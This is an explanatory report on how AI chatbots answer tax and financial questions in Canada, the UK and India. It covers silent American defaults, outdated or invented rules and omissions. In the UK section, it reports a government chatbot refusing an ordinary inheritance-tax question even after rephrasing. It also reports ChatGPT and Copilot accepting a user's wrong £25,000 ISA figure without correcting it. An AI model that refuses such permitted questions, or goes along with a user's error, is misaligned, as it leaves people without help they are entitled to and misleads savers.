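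A developer described such a case on OpenAI's forum in *Models are told the user is in the USA*. When the developer asked GPT-5.5 through the programming interface (API) which country they were in, it answered that it didn't know. With the web search tool available but no location set, it answered that they were probably in the United States. Its explanation cited a line in its instructions: "The user is in an estimated location of United States." A forum reply called the behaviour expected and advised developers to set the location themselves. The developer objected that they didn't know where their users were, but found that sending a location setting without a country removed the assumption.

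This is one developer's demonstration, and another participant who tried a search without a location did not get the same result. OpenAI's *web search* documentation describes a different interface, in which the tool receives no location if the developer doesn't set one. *WildSEEK* used GPT-5.4 and doesn't mention a location setting, so the forum case is only a possible explanation for that model's increase. If the same thing happened there, GPT-5.4 was acting on false information about the user, and a developer could fix the problem without changing the model. Claude comes from a different company, so its larger increase needs another explanation.

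A search may also return pages from the wrong country. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three search engines with four language models that could search the web, using questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries. When the questions were in the local language and the user's location was in the country concerned, 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, even though the researchers had set the location wherever the model's interface allowed it.

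The study tested older models and covered news, which a foreign source can still report correctly. A foreign tax page is more dangerous because it may describe a different law. But not all the foreign sources were American, and search without a location doesn't always favour American pages. In the forum discussion, one such search for "latest news" returned mostly sites from Britain, India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria.

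Searching more websites did not seem to prevent American answers. For factual questions, Claude's searches returned 5,844 different sites and GPT-5.4's returned 802, yet Claude had the higher failure rate. Search didn't reliably improve factual accuracy either. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini's score rose from 0.867 to 0.916, GPT-5.4's barely changed and Claude's fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini clearly improved on both measures, so the effect of search on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

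### How reliable the grades are

Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand to check the AI grader, and they often disagreed with each other about US bias. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after discussion, the lowest of the criteria with published agreement. The two labellers in the Brown audit reached 0.78, perhaps because it is easier to identify which country an answer is about than to judge whether it treats that country as the norm.

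In one published example, someone asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the model clearly assumed the United States, listing the IRS and other American agencies. In another, someone asked for the easiest way to make the most money, and the suggestions included selling things on Craigslist and delivering food for DoorDash. These companies may be of little use to a reader in India, but the answer doesn't apply American law to her. Some of the failures may therefore involve American habits and brands rather than the wrong rules.

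The main text gives the AI grader, GPT-5.4-mini, a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.75, pooled across the criteria. Precision falls when the grader marks good answers as bad, and recall falls when it misses bad ones. The appendix gives those figures for another grader, Qwen3.6-27B, and lists GPT-5.4-mini's as 0.80 and 0.84. For US bias, both graders have an accuracy of 0.83, a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.82, based on only 31 answers.

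These scores seem to be averages of separate scores for passing and failing answers, because otherwise they wouldn't fit the published F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If most of the 31 answers were acceptable, one set of counts reproduces all the scores: the researchers failed 5 answers, and the grader failed 8, including 4 of those 5. Half of the grader's fails would then be false alarms. The sample is too small to correct the overall rates, but the 9% may include many answers that a person would have passed.

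### How 9% and 24% can both be right

The 24% of English answers that were American in the Brown audit came from prompts that all depended on the country and never named one. In *WildSEEK*, many questions can't produce a failure. If a user names the United States, an American answer is correct, and the rubric also passes "genuinely universal" content such as biology or mathematics. These passes stay in the total and bring the failure rate down:

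*overall failure rate = share of questions that depend on an unnamed country × failure rate on those questions*

Ceron and colleagues don't publish the share of *WildSEEK* questions whose answers depend on a country the user didn't name. If it is 38% and models failed 24% of those questions, the overall failure rate would be about 9%. If it is only 20%, the models must have failed about 46% of them to produce the same overall rate. Financial and legal questions make up 37% of the collection, but many of them, including the one about job interviews, have much the same answer in most countries.

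An answer that says it is about the United States passes in *WildSEEK* but still counts as American in the audit, so such answers would make the *WildSEEK* rate lower even if both graded identical answers. A general answer that gives one American limit as universal could have the opposite effect, because it could fail in *WildSEEK* while the Brown annotator might have labelled it generic. Mor-Lan and colleagues were stricter than either when they tested questions that named a country. Their grader recorded an American answer even if the model mentioned it only to contrast it with the local one.

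The two studies also used different kinds of questions. Wang and Suresh wrote their prompts to expose a model's default, and they say the prompts are not a representative sample of what people ask. Real questions hint at the country more often. GPT-5.4 was the only model in both studies, but in both Wang and Suresh's results and *WildSEEK*'s results without search, the Gemini model gave American answers most often and GPT-5.4 least often, with the Claude model in between.

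The 9% probably understates how often a model would assume the United States when someone asks about a pension limit without naming a country, because it includes many questions for which the country doesn't matter. The 24% could be too high or too low, since the audit's prompts were broader than a request for one figure. *WildSEEK* gives no separate rate for its 888 financial questions, and such a rate would be hard to interpret because some of those questions are about careers and trading software.

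An answer can fail in *WildSEEK* and still give the user the right country's rules. If the person who asked about bank deposits lives in Ohio, the FDIC answer is right for her even though the chatbot never checked where she lives. To estimate how many users got the wrong country's rules, researchers would need to know where the users who received failing answers lived. A useful next test would include only financial questions whose answers depend on a country the user didn't name, and record separately whether the model asked for the country, stated its assumption, or answered for the United States without saying so.

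## Canada: American tax rules in clients' plans

*WildSEEK* graded answers but did not track what users did with them. In the 2026 tax season, Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, described one client's plan in *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, an article in the small-business magazine CanadianSME. The client, a business owner, had built the plan on an AI tool's answer and was convinced that the tax planning technique would work. When Lewis's firm asked where the idea came from, the client showed them the prompt and the reply, not having realised that the guidance was about US tax rules.

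Lewis says the strategy would not have applied to a Canadian resident and could have caused problems with the client's tax filing. The firm caught it first, so the client probably lost little more than time. Lewis doesn't name the tool or the technique. He also doesn't quote the prompt, so it isn't clear whether the client mentioned Canada. His comment that models can miss the difference "unless the user is very precise" suggests that the client did not.

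The wording of the reply is also unknown. Lewis thought it was clearly American, but he is an accountant. It may have begun with the words "under US federal law", in which case the client overlooked a stated assumption and a more prominent label might have helped. Or it may only have cited rules that a Canadian professional would recognise as foreign, without labelling them as American, which would make it a silent default.

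The article comes from Dext, which sells bookkeeping software, and it ends by promoting Dext's own AI assistant for accountants. Lewis's story is plausible, but it is a single anecdote that Dext chose to circulate. The article's other two accountants describe errors that have nothing to do with where the client lives. One warns that AI tools may recommend incorporating a business for the lower tax rate without considering how the owner will take the money out. The other had a client who asked an AI tool to sort his bank transactions. The tool counted personal payments as business expenses and underestimated his tax by thousands of dollars.

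### What the Dext survey counted

The polling company Censuswide surveyed 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers for Dext in the first two weeks of December 2025. Dext's *Canadian businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2026) gives the results. Of the respondents, 11% said they saw client mistakes caused by public AI tools daily, 29% weekly and about a quarter monthly. Only 7% had never seen one. Among those who had, 44% spent up to three hours a month on corrections, 27% spent four to six hours and 11% spent seven to ten.

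The most common error was misinterpreting business expenses, which 44% of respondents reported, followed by wrong tax claims or charges (43%), poor personal tax planning (36%), payroll mistakes (35%) and bad tax planning for the business (35%). None of these categories separates foreign rules from Canadian ones. An incorrect tax claim, for example, could involve an American deduction or an expired Canadian one. The survey therefore doesn't measure how often Canadian clients use American rules.

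Half of the respondents knew of businesses that had lost money because of incorrect or misleading AI advice. CanadianSME misreported this as half of all businesses having lost money. If each of the 500 respondents served 100 businesses, and half knew of one that had lost money, that would be 250 businesses out of 50,000, or 0.5%, and fewer if two respondents had the same business in mind. The same caution applies to the 50% in Dext's *UK businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2025) and the 63% in Dext's *Australian businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2026).

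The survey also covers only mistakes that reach a professional. The head of Prosper Canada, an anti-poverty charity, says that people with modest incomes find it hard to get reliable tax advice (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop*). If they prepare their own returns with a chatbot's help, no accountant sees any mistakes. Even clients who have an accountant may not accept the correction. 70% of Dext's respondents had seen more clients using AI answers to question or challenge professional advice.

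### Warnings from advisers and the tax agency

Bharathi Sandhu, a financial adviser in British Columbia, told Balakrishnan that chatbots often make mistakes about Canadian capital gains tax, dividends and withdrawals from RRSP retirement accounts. She did not say whether the chatbots had used American rules or got the Canadian ones wrong.

Other professional warnings are mostly about outdated or invented information. CPA Canada, the accountants' national body, cautions in *Tax season 2026* (2026) that AI tools may not find the tax agency's latest position, and that people outside the profession may not recognise a wrong answer. The tax preparation company H&R Block warns of false or outdated answers about deductions and benefits. Both organisations are promoting an alternative, since CPA Canada's piece is sponsored content for its own research platform and H&R Block sells tax filing.

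Benjamin Alarie, whose company Blue J makes AI tools for accountants, told Balakrishnan that AI is less likely to make mistakes when professionals use it, because they know that the rules differ by country, province and tax year. For some questions, telling a chatbot "I live in Canada" isn't enough, because an Ontario tax rate doesn't apply to someone in Alberta.

The Canada Revenue Agency told Balakrishnan that it updates its tax pages so that AI tools can find reliable information. This should help chatbots avoid outdated rules, but only if they look for a Canadian page. Paul Craig, a web developer in Ottawa, has built a free chatbot called TaxGPT that relies mainly on the agency's website, which should make American answers much less likely. The agency has also published a warning about AI, *What you need to know about protecting yourself from AI-generated tax scams*, but it deals with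 fraud.

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer might ask the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) directly, but its answers are not dependable either. In October 2025, Auditor General Karen Hogan reported that the agency's chatbot, Charlie, gave correct information about a third of the time, according to Escoto, writing for the broadcaster CJME. Charlie used prepared scripts, and the agency has since introduced a generative AI chatbot, as Global News reported. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) adds that the agency's staff gave accurate answers to fewer than one in five callers. Neither Charlie nor the staff had to determine which country's rules applied, so these were errors about Canadian rules.

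### C$500 too much in a TFSA

Suppose a Canadian who has used all her contribution room from earlier years asks a chatbot how much she can put into her tax-free savings account (TFSA) in 2026. The chatbot answers "$7,500", which is the American limit for IRAs. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Before you contribute to a TFSA* gives the Canadian limit as C$7,000, so if she contributes C$7,500 in January, she will be C$500 over.

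The agency charges 1% a month on the highest excess in the account during that month:

*C$500 × 1% × 12 months = C$60*

On 1 January 2027 she gets new contribution room, which absorbs the excess and stops the charge. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Examples* include a saver who had the same C$500 excess for a full year and owed the same C$60. Taking the money out early reduces the tax, but she would owe C$5 for that month even if she corrected the mistake the next day. She would have owed no tax on the same excess in an RRSP, because savers can exceed its limit by C$2,000 before the tax applies, a margin the TFSA doesn't have.

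The cost grows if she repeats the mistake, because each year's excess uses up some of the next year's room. The table assumes that she pays in C$7,500 every January and makes no withdrawals, and that neither country changes its limit.

| Year | Room on 1 January | Paid in | Excess | Tax for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | C$7,000 | C$7,500 | C$500 | C$60 |
| 2027 | C$6,500 | C$7,500 | C$1,000 | C$120 |
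| 2028 | C$6,000 | C$7,500 | C$1,500 | C$180 |

If she were 50 or older, the chatbot might add the American catch-up contribution of $1,100. Following that advice would put her C$1,600 over the limit in the first year, and she would owe C$192. A saver with at least C$1,600 of unused room from earlier years could follow either American figure in 2026 and owe nothing.

She may well not find out until the following year, when the Canada Revenue Agency typically sends a letter or a notice of assessment, according to Investment Executive. By then she owes tax for every month the excess stayed in the account. Her online tax account may also be out of date. In an example from the agency's *Calculate your TFSA contribution room*, a saver relies on the figure in her online account, which does not yet reflect an earlier contribution, and contributes C$4,000 too much.

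Past experience could also mislead her. In 2025 the IRA and TFSA limits were both $7,000, so an American answer would have given her the right amount. If she had checked it against the agency's website that year, she would have had good reason to trust the chatbot in 2026.

Using a Canadian limit that doesn't apply to the client can cost far more. The agency gives the example of David, who became a resident of Canada in 2024 and put C$95,000 into a TFSA. That is the total of all the annual limits since 2009, but his contribution room began only when he became a resident, so he was entitled to C$7,000. The tax on the other C$88,000 is C$880 a month. A chatbot told that David lived in Canada could still make this mistake if it didn't ask when he became a resident.

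### A mortgage deduction that does not exist

Homeowners in the United States can deduct the interest on up to $750,000 of mortgage debt from their taxable income, with a higher limit for some older loans, according to the IRS's *Publication 936*. Canada generally doesn't allow this deduction for a personal home, as the accountancy firm Crowe explains in *Interest Deductibility for Homeowners*. Canada's Income Tax Act lets borrowers deduct interest only if they use the money to earn income, a requirement at issue in a case before the Tax Court of Canada.

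Suppose a woman in Ontario with a taxable income of C$80,000 is about to buy a home with a mortgage of C$400,000. The lender nesto has advertised a five-year fixed rate of 4.09%. If she repays the loan over 25 years, she will pay about C$16,000 in interest in the first year. She asks a chatbot whether mortgage interest is tax-deductible, and it says yes. At her combined tax rate of 29.65%, she expects to save:

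*C$16,000 × 29.65% = C$4,744*

She would save no tax, so her budget is short by almost C$400 a month. Over the five-year term, she would pay about C$76,000 in interest and expect to save about C$22,600 in tax.

The chatbot's answer would be incomplete even for an American. Americans can deduct mortgage interest only if they itemise, which means listing their deductions instead of taking the standard deduction.

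In the first year, the mortgage error is nearly 80 times as large as the TFSA error, but the two amounts are different kinds of loss. The saver owes an extra C$60 in tax, while the homeowner owes the same tax as before but has planned to spend money she won't have. The mistake costs her nothing if she discovers it before buying, but if she has already chosen a more expensive home because of the expected saving, she may struggle to make the payments for years. If she claims the deduction on her return, she would have to repay the tax and might also owe interest or a penalty.

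The TFSA error is probably harder to avoid by chance, because an extra C$500 looks like an ordinary contribution, whereas a mortgage broker or an accountant may correct a homeowner before she signs.

### Why the answer looks Canadian

In the Brown audit, English prompts were the ones that drew American answers, so a Canadian who writes in English has little protection from them. The dollar sign in "$7,500" won't alert her that an answer is American, though it might alert a British saver. The TFSA and the Roth IRA also share the same basic tax design, so descriptions of them sound much alike.

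A Canadian who checks the mortgage answer online might even think it is right, because the Canadian rule has exceptions. Homeowners who rent out part of the building can claim the share of their expenses for the rented area, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Rental expenses you cannot deduct*. People who borrow against their home to invest may also be able to deduct that interest. Advisers also suggest ways to rearrange debts so that the interest is deductible. In an example from CIBC Wood Gundy, a man who wants to buy a new home sells his old one to his parents, then borrows money to buy it back as a rental property. He can deduct the interest on that loan, but he could not deduct the interest on an ordinary mortgage for the new home.

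These exceptions depend on how the owner uses the money now. In one judgment in the Federal Court Reports, the owner could no longer deduct the mortgage interest once the house stopped being a rental property. But a reader who skims RBC Wealth Management's page *How to make your personal mortgage tax deductible in Canada* could easily conclude that the chatbot was right.

Pages about American tax rules can also mention Canada. In March 2025, someone asked on a forum run by the tax software company Intuit, *Can I deduct mortgage interest paid on my primary residence in Canada?* In the accepted answer, Mike9241 (2025) wrote that the interest is deductible wherever the home is, and told the owner to follow US rules and convert the payments into US dollars. This is good advice for someone who files an American tax return and owns a home in Canada. But a chatbot that found the page could tell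 a Canadian taxpayer that the interest is deductible and leave out the instructions about US rules and dollars.

Canadians also come across the American mortgage interest deduction without AI. The personal finance site Money.ca, in *When (or How) is Mortgage Interest Tax Deductible*, notes that readers may have heard of it from American financial advice. Someone who already half believes that mortgage interest is deductible has little reason to question a chatbot that says it is. An accountant who sees the mistake on a client's return also can't assume a chatbot caused it, unless the client can produce the conversation, as Lewis's client did.

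## United Kingdom: errors when the country is known

A Canadian who tells a chatbot where she lives can avoid getting American rules, but the Canadian rule it gives her may still be wrong. British tests are useful for studying this problem because many of their questions make the country clear. Someone who asks about ISAs, council tax or HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, almost certainly means the United Kingdom.

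In September 2025 the consumer association Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, the AI search engine Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results). The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. The researchers used a British internet address and a clean browser each time.

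Experts from Which?, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (such as warning users to seek professional advice). Google produced an overview for only 28 of the questions, so there were 228 answers. According to UKTN's *Consumer group warns against trusting AI financial advice* (2025), which reported the results that November, about one in six British AI users "always or often" rely on the tools for financial matters.

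In 2026, Which? ran a smaller test, asking the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance. The table gives the scores from both tests.

| Tool | 2025 test, overall | 2026 test, overall | 2026 test, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
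| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

These are average marks, so 58% for accuracy doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. The lower scores in 2026 don't show that the tools got worse, because the questions and marking scheme were different.

### An ISA allowance of £25,000

One of the 2025 questions contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct it and gave advice on investing the full £25,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

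This mistake was about a British rule, and the advice could lead a saver to exceed a British limit. "ISA" and the pound sign already identified the country, so adding "I live in the UK" to the question would have given the chatbots no new information.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT and Copilot had the wrong limit or merely accepted the user's. A chatbot might give £20,000 when someone asks for the limit, yet go along with a user who assumes £25,000. Asking each tool directly for the allowance would have shown which. Each tool also answered only once, so ChatGPT might have caught the mistake on another attempt. Still, people do put wrong figures into their questions, and a saver who got a wrong limit from one chat might repeat it in the next.

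Even specifying the UK can be too broad. Laughlin found that the tools often overlooked how rules differ between parts of the country, particularly on legal questions. Which? advises users to say whether they mean England and Wales or Scotland.

One answer in the 2025 test applied a rule meant for other travellers. Asked "Do I need travel insurance?", ChatGPT said that it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, the European countries that share a common border system. Which? points out that the law requires this only of people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. The question didn't name a country, and the British internet address evidently didn't prevent the error.

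### What the tools asked about a mortgage

In the 2026 test, the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, which no tool can answer without more information about the borrower. If a tool asked for details, they said the user was employed, earned £35,000 and had saved £10,000 for a deposit. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for the salary and the deposit, while Gemini and AI Overviews initially asked only for the salary.

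The tools could ask for a missing fact, but they didn't reliably ask which country the user was in. Which? found that they tended to give American information unless the question made clear that the user was in the UK. When the researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without naming the UK, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all included information irrelevant to a British customer. ChatGPT and Gemini gave the American rule, under which insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a customer who followed the American rule might fail to declare one.

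The difference may be how complete an answer looks. A chatbot can't give a mortgage figure without a salary, but a paragraph about travel insurance can seem complete even if it describes another country's insurers. Which? doesn't say how many of the 15 questions got American answers, but it gives a second example, a request for investment tips.

The tools also made mistakes about Britain. ChatGPT sent someone looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, and invented a savings product when asked for the best rates. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that hadn't applied since October 2024.

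An outdated British tax rate can cause a larger error than an American one. Until October 2024, higher-rate taxpayers paid 20% on gains from shares, compared with 24% now. A higher-rate taxpayer with a £10,000 gain would owe £1,680 after the £3,000 exemption. At the old rate, she would expect to pay £1,400 and end up £280 short. At the American rate of 15% on the whole gain, she would be £180 short.

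Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample. This is a fair criticism of the ranking, since only eight points separate the top and bottom tools. OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with search switched on gave different results. Neither objection accounts for the specific errors, but both mean that the test can't show how common such errors are.

### Saturn's 43% pass rate

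A much larger British test comes from Saturn, a company that sells AI tools to financial advisers. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports that 18 models made mistakes in 57% of their answers to 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. According to Mint, Saturn commissioned the work in July 2026 from an experienced paraplanner, someone who prepares research and reports for financial advisers. The paraplanner asked every model each question five times, for a total of 10,890 answers.

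The overall pass rate was 43%, excluding one model that its developer had since retired. Free models passed 37% of the time and paid ones about 51%. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on did best, at 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst of the free models, passed 18% of the time. Average accuracy was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules and asked for precise figures. Some models failed the hardest questions 99% of the time, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

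The pass standard was strict. An answer had to include every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential, and a single omission made it fail. This lowers the pass rate quickly as questions become more complicated. Suppose a model gets each required point right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of passing a question with eight such points is:

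*0.9⁸ = 0.43*

With 20 points, the chance falls to 12%. These point counts are only illustrative, but they show that a model could get nine out of ten individual points right and still produce Saturn's headline results.

Randall also gives the shares of failures that had particular causes. The following breakdown applies those shares to the overall failure rate of 57% to show the number of failures from each cause per 100 answers, assuming Saturn put each failure in one category.

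| Result | Share of failures | Answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | None | 43.0 |
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covered | 37.1% | 21.1 |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5 |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5 |
| Gave outdated guidance | 2.3% | 1.3 |
| Failed for other reasons | 36.1% | 20.6 |

More than half of the failures were therefore omissions. About 5 answers in 100 failed because of invented or outdated rules. Even if all the failures in the last row also included false statements, only about 25 answers in 100 would contain false statements. That is still a lot for advice about pensions and tax, but well below 57 in 100.

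An omission can do as much harm as a false statement. When the paraplanner asked a free model which debts to pay off first, the answer was those with the highest interest rates. It left out that unpaid rent or council tax can have much more serious consequences in Britain than a credit card balance. Someone behind on her rent could lose her home by following the common rule of thumb of paying the most expensive debt first.

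Other answers were false. One model said that student loan repayments stop when a graduate leaves the UK for good, but moving abroad could increase the monthly repayments, according to Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money*. Another answer, about pensions, could have exposed the user to a tax charge of up to £17,500.

None of these categories separates out answers that applied another country's rules, so any such answers are counted under other types of failure. The examples concern British debts, loans and pensions, and Mint describes the findings as specific to the UK. Saturn's figures therefore mainly measure how well models handle British rules.

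Saturn's customers include more than 750 advice firms, which benefit if people distrust free chatbots. This doesn't make the findings false, but the company chose a standard that few answers could meet, and the results depend heavily on what the paraplanner considered essential. The comparison between free and paid models is more informative than the 43% figure because both were held to the same standard.

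### A chatbot confined to government pages

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, launched in May 2026 and answers only from the government's own website, which has more than 80,000 pages. The country is therefore never in doubt, and the chatbot is unlikely to quote an American contribution limit, but it still makes errors about British rules. In final testing, it was 90% accurate, according to Which?. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the other 10% of answers did not match official guidance in every detail.

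Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked the chatbot whether a £1,000 pay rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. It replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, although parents lose the benefit once their income passes £100,000. Neidle also asked about selling two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot said the tax would depend on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax, which doesn't apply to a MacBook.

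A journalist at Which? asked a chatbot about tax on rental income. It correctly said that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the deadline for new landlords to register. It didn't explain that landlords must choose between that allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that they can't simply deduct mortgage interest. When the journalist asked how to reduce inheritance tax, the chatbot refused to answer, even after she rephrased the question.

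The 90% can't be compared directly with Saturn's 43%, because the questions and standards differed. But a chatbot restricted to the right country's official pages can still leave out an important condition or tell a parent that a limit doesn't exist.

### When the right system comes with the wrong rule

*Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) asked the same questions with and without a clue to the right rules, which neither Which? nor Saturn did. It covered two financial systems, Islamic and Western. Under Islamic finance standards, for example, a borrower who pays late owes a non-compounding penalty that goes to charity, whereas under the American lending rules in the study, the borrower owes late fees and interest.

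The researchers wrote 304 questions that each had four possible answers: a correct and an incorrect one for each system. They removed Islamic financial terms from the questions, then put a short personal statement in front, such as "I want a Shariah-compliant option" or "I live in Riyadh". They tested 12 models in English and Arabic. The four answers make it possible to separate two steps, as with a tax question:

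*share of answers that are right for the user = share that use the user's system × share of those that are correct*

The table applies this to someone who wants an Islamic product and asks in English, with and without the sentence about Shariah. The last two columns are products of the published rates.

| Model | Chose an Islamic answer, no request | Chose an Islamic answer, with request | Islamic answers that were wrong, with request | Right for this user, no request | Right for this user, with request |
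|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.1% | 99.0% | 7.5% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 98.7% | 5.7% | 40% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3% | 98.0% | 11.4% | 26% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% | 96.4% | 57.0% | 3% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.2% | 97.0% | 66.1% | 5% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 62.5% | 75.3% | 1% | 15% |

The request nearly always led Gemma and Qwen to choose an option from the Islamic system, but usually the wrong one. Guessing at random between the two Islamic options would have been wrong only half the time. The wrong options were designed to be tempting, with the same kinds of standard numbers and citations as the correct ones. A test that recorded only which system a model chose would have given both models nearly full marks.

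The request still raised the user's chance of a correct Islamic answer, from about 3% to 41% with Gemma and from 40% to 93% with Gemini. But with Gemma, it also raised her chance of a wrong Islamic answer from about 1% to 55%. She might have found a Western answer easier to reject, because she could see that it involved interest.

Gemma, Qwen and Llama made fewer mistakes about Western finance. On 64 questions that only Western rules covered, models outside the strongest group were right 80% to 85% of the time, so they weren't simply bad at finance. In six of the eight open models examined internally, the correct Islamic option was ahead at an earlier stage of the computation and then fell behind the wrong one. These models may have learned some of the rules without using them reliably, but this part of the analysis doesn't establish why the correct option fell behind.

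Saying "I live in Riyadh" increased the share of Islamic answers by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 66 for asking for a Shariah-compliant option. The smaller increase for Riyadh may be reasonable, because conventional banks also operate in Saudi Arabia and a resident could want either kind. But a sentence about Tehran increased the share by only 22 points, even though Iran has only Islamic banking. The models seemed to associate the cities with Islam rather than with their countries' banking laws.

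A sentence about London reduced the share of Islamic answers by about 3 points, and for most models the share could not have fallen much further. This does not show whether a Londoner would get British rules. The study's "Western" answers drew on American lending and securities law as well as international standards, so an answer could count as correct and still be wrong for someone in Britain.

The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about tax. It was also a multiple-choice test, and Elbadry and colleagues didn't try every order of the options or systematically vary the questions' wording. The three strongest models got 6% to 11% of their Islamic answers wrong after the request, and newer models may do better. The gap between strong and weak models is probably the most relevant result for a British user, because it resembles the gap Saturn found between paid and free models.

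### No compensation for a wrong answer

A saver who loses money on a chatbot's advice has little protection, whether the chatbot applied an American rule or misstated a British one. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots, although a tool designed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* warns that users of general chatbots have no safety net if things go wrong.

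In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation through the official schemes for customers of financial firms. The FCA offers five tips for using AI, including checking its sources, but none is to tell the chatbot where you live. A review that the FCA commissioned has discussed whether AI firms might have to compensate consumers for inaccurate advice.

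Tax mistakes also remain the user's responsibility. According to Which?'s *4 ways AI can help with your tax return*, HMRC says that people who use AI tools must still check their returns, and it may fine those who haven't taken reasonable care. This applies even if the wrong answer came from GOV.UK Chat. HMRC can sometimes be bound by its own incorrect advice, but Which? thinks users are unlikely to succeed with that argument because the app repeatedly tells them to check the official pages.

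LBC's *Can HMRC look into your AI chat history?* reports that from May 2027 HMRC will also be able to request records of how someone used AI for a tax return, provided it has a lawful basis. HMRC would use them to check whether people have paid enough tax, but they could also show whether a mistake came from applying another country's rule.

HMRC has also tried to improve the information that chatbots find. Early in 2026, search engines and AI summaries were giving businesses the wrong deadlines for value-added tax. HMRC traced the mistake to a single website, according to Rees in *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation*. Other sites had copied it, people had spread it on social media, and AI tools had picked it up. A business owner who checked a second website could have found the same error.

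In response, HMRC has set up an alert system called "HMRC Verified" and told its staff to write guidance that language models can use easily. It also plans to send "digital ambassadors" to forums such as Reddit to point people to the correct rules. HMRC says language models have since highlighted the right information, but Rees gives no figures or independent test.

HMRC issued separate guidance for tax software in January 2026. ICAS's *HMRC gives guidance to software developers on the use of AI* explains that HMRC expects AI features to draw on sources such as its own publications, legislation and case law. The software should also "clearly flag" complicated rules to the taxpayer, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on AI Use in Tax Software* (2026). Following this guidance would largely prevent American answers in a product for British tax returns, but the guidance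 is for developers of commercial tax software, not for general chatbots.

HMRC's efforts should mainly reduce outdated and invented British rules in chatbot answers. They will do little for someone in Leeds who asks about "tax on shares" and gets an answer based on an IRS web page, because that page is accurate about American tax.

### How far naming the country helps

Naming the user's country largely prevents American answers. In *LUCid*, almost every answer then suited that country. This takes only a few words and is worth doing, but the model can still get British rules wrong. In Saturn's test, between 5% and 25% of answers appear to have contained such mistakes, and roughly another 32% left out something the paraplanner considered essential.

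Errors are easier to find when the country is known. A user who knows that an answer is meant to be British can compare the figure with the government's page, whereas someone given an unlabelled American limit may not know which official source to check. Users can also improve their questions by asking "What is the ISA allowance for 2026–27?" instead of supplying a figure themselves, and by mentioning if they live in Scotland. Even the best model in Saturn's test failed two times out of three on the hardest questions, so users would do better to ask an adviser about decisions that combine several tax rules.

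## India: assumed residence and outdated tax rules

Even a user who specifies that she is asking about Indian tax may not say whether India treats her as a resident, a fact that changes the answer. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle such gaps in questions about Indian mutual funds. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assumed that the investor was a resident in all 20 runs in which her profile didn't say.

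The researchers work at TIFIN, a financial technology firm. They chose mutual funds because Indian rules define them precisely and their daily prices are public, so software can calculate the correct answer for each possible meaning of a question.

### Frame collapse

Every Indian mutual fund comes in two versions that hold the same investments. Investors buy the Direct version without a distributor, while the fees for the Regular version include a distributor's commission. In the three years to 30 September 2026, the Direct version of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund returned 14.72% a year and the Regular version 13.97%. On ₹1 million, the difference over the three years is about ₹29,300. If a user asks for the fund's return and a chatbot answers "13.97%", the figure is correct for the Regular version, but the user may own the Direct version.

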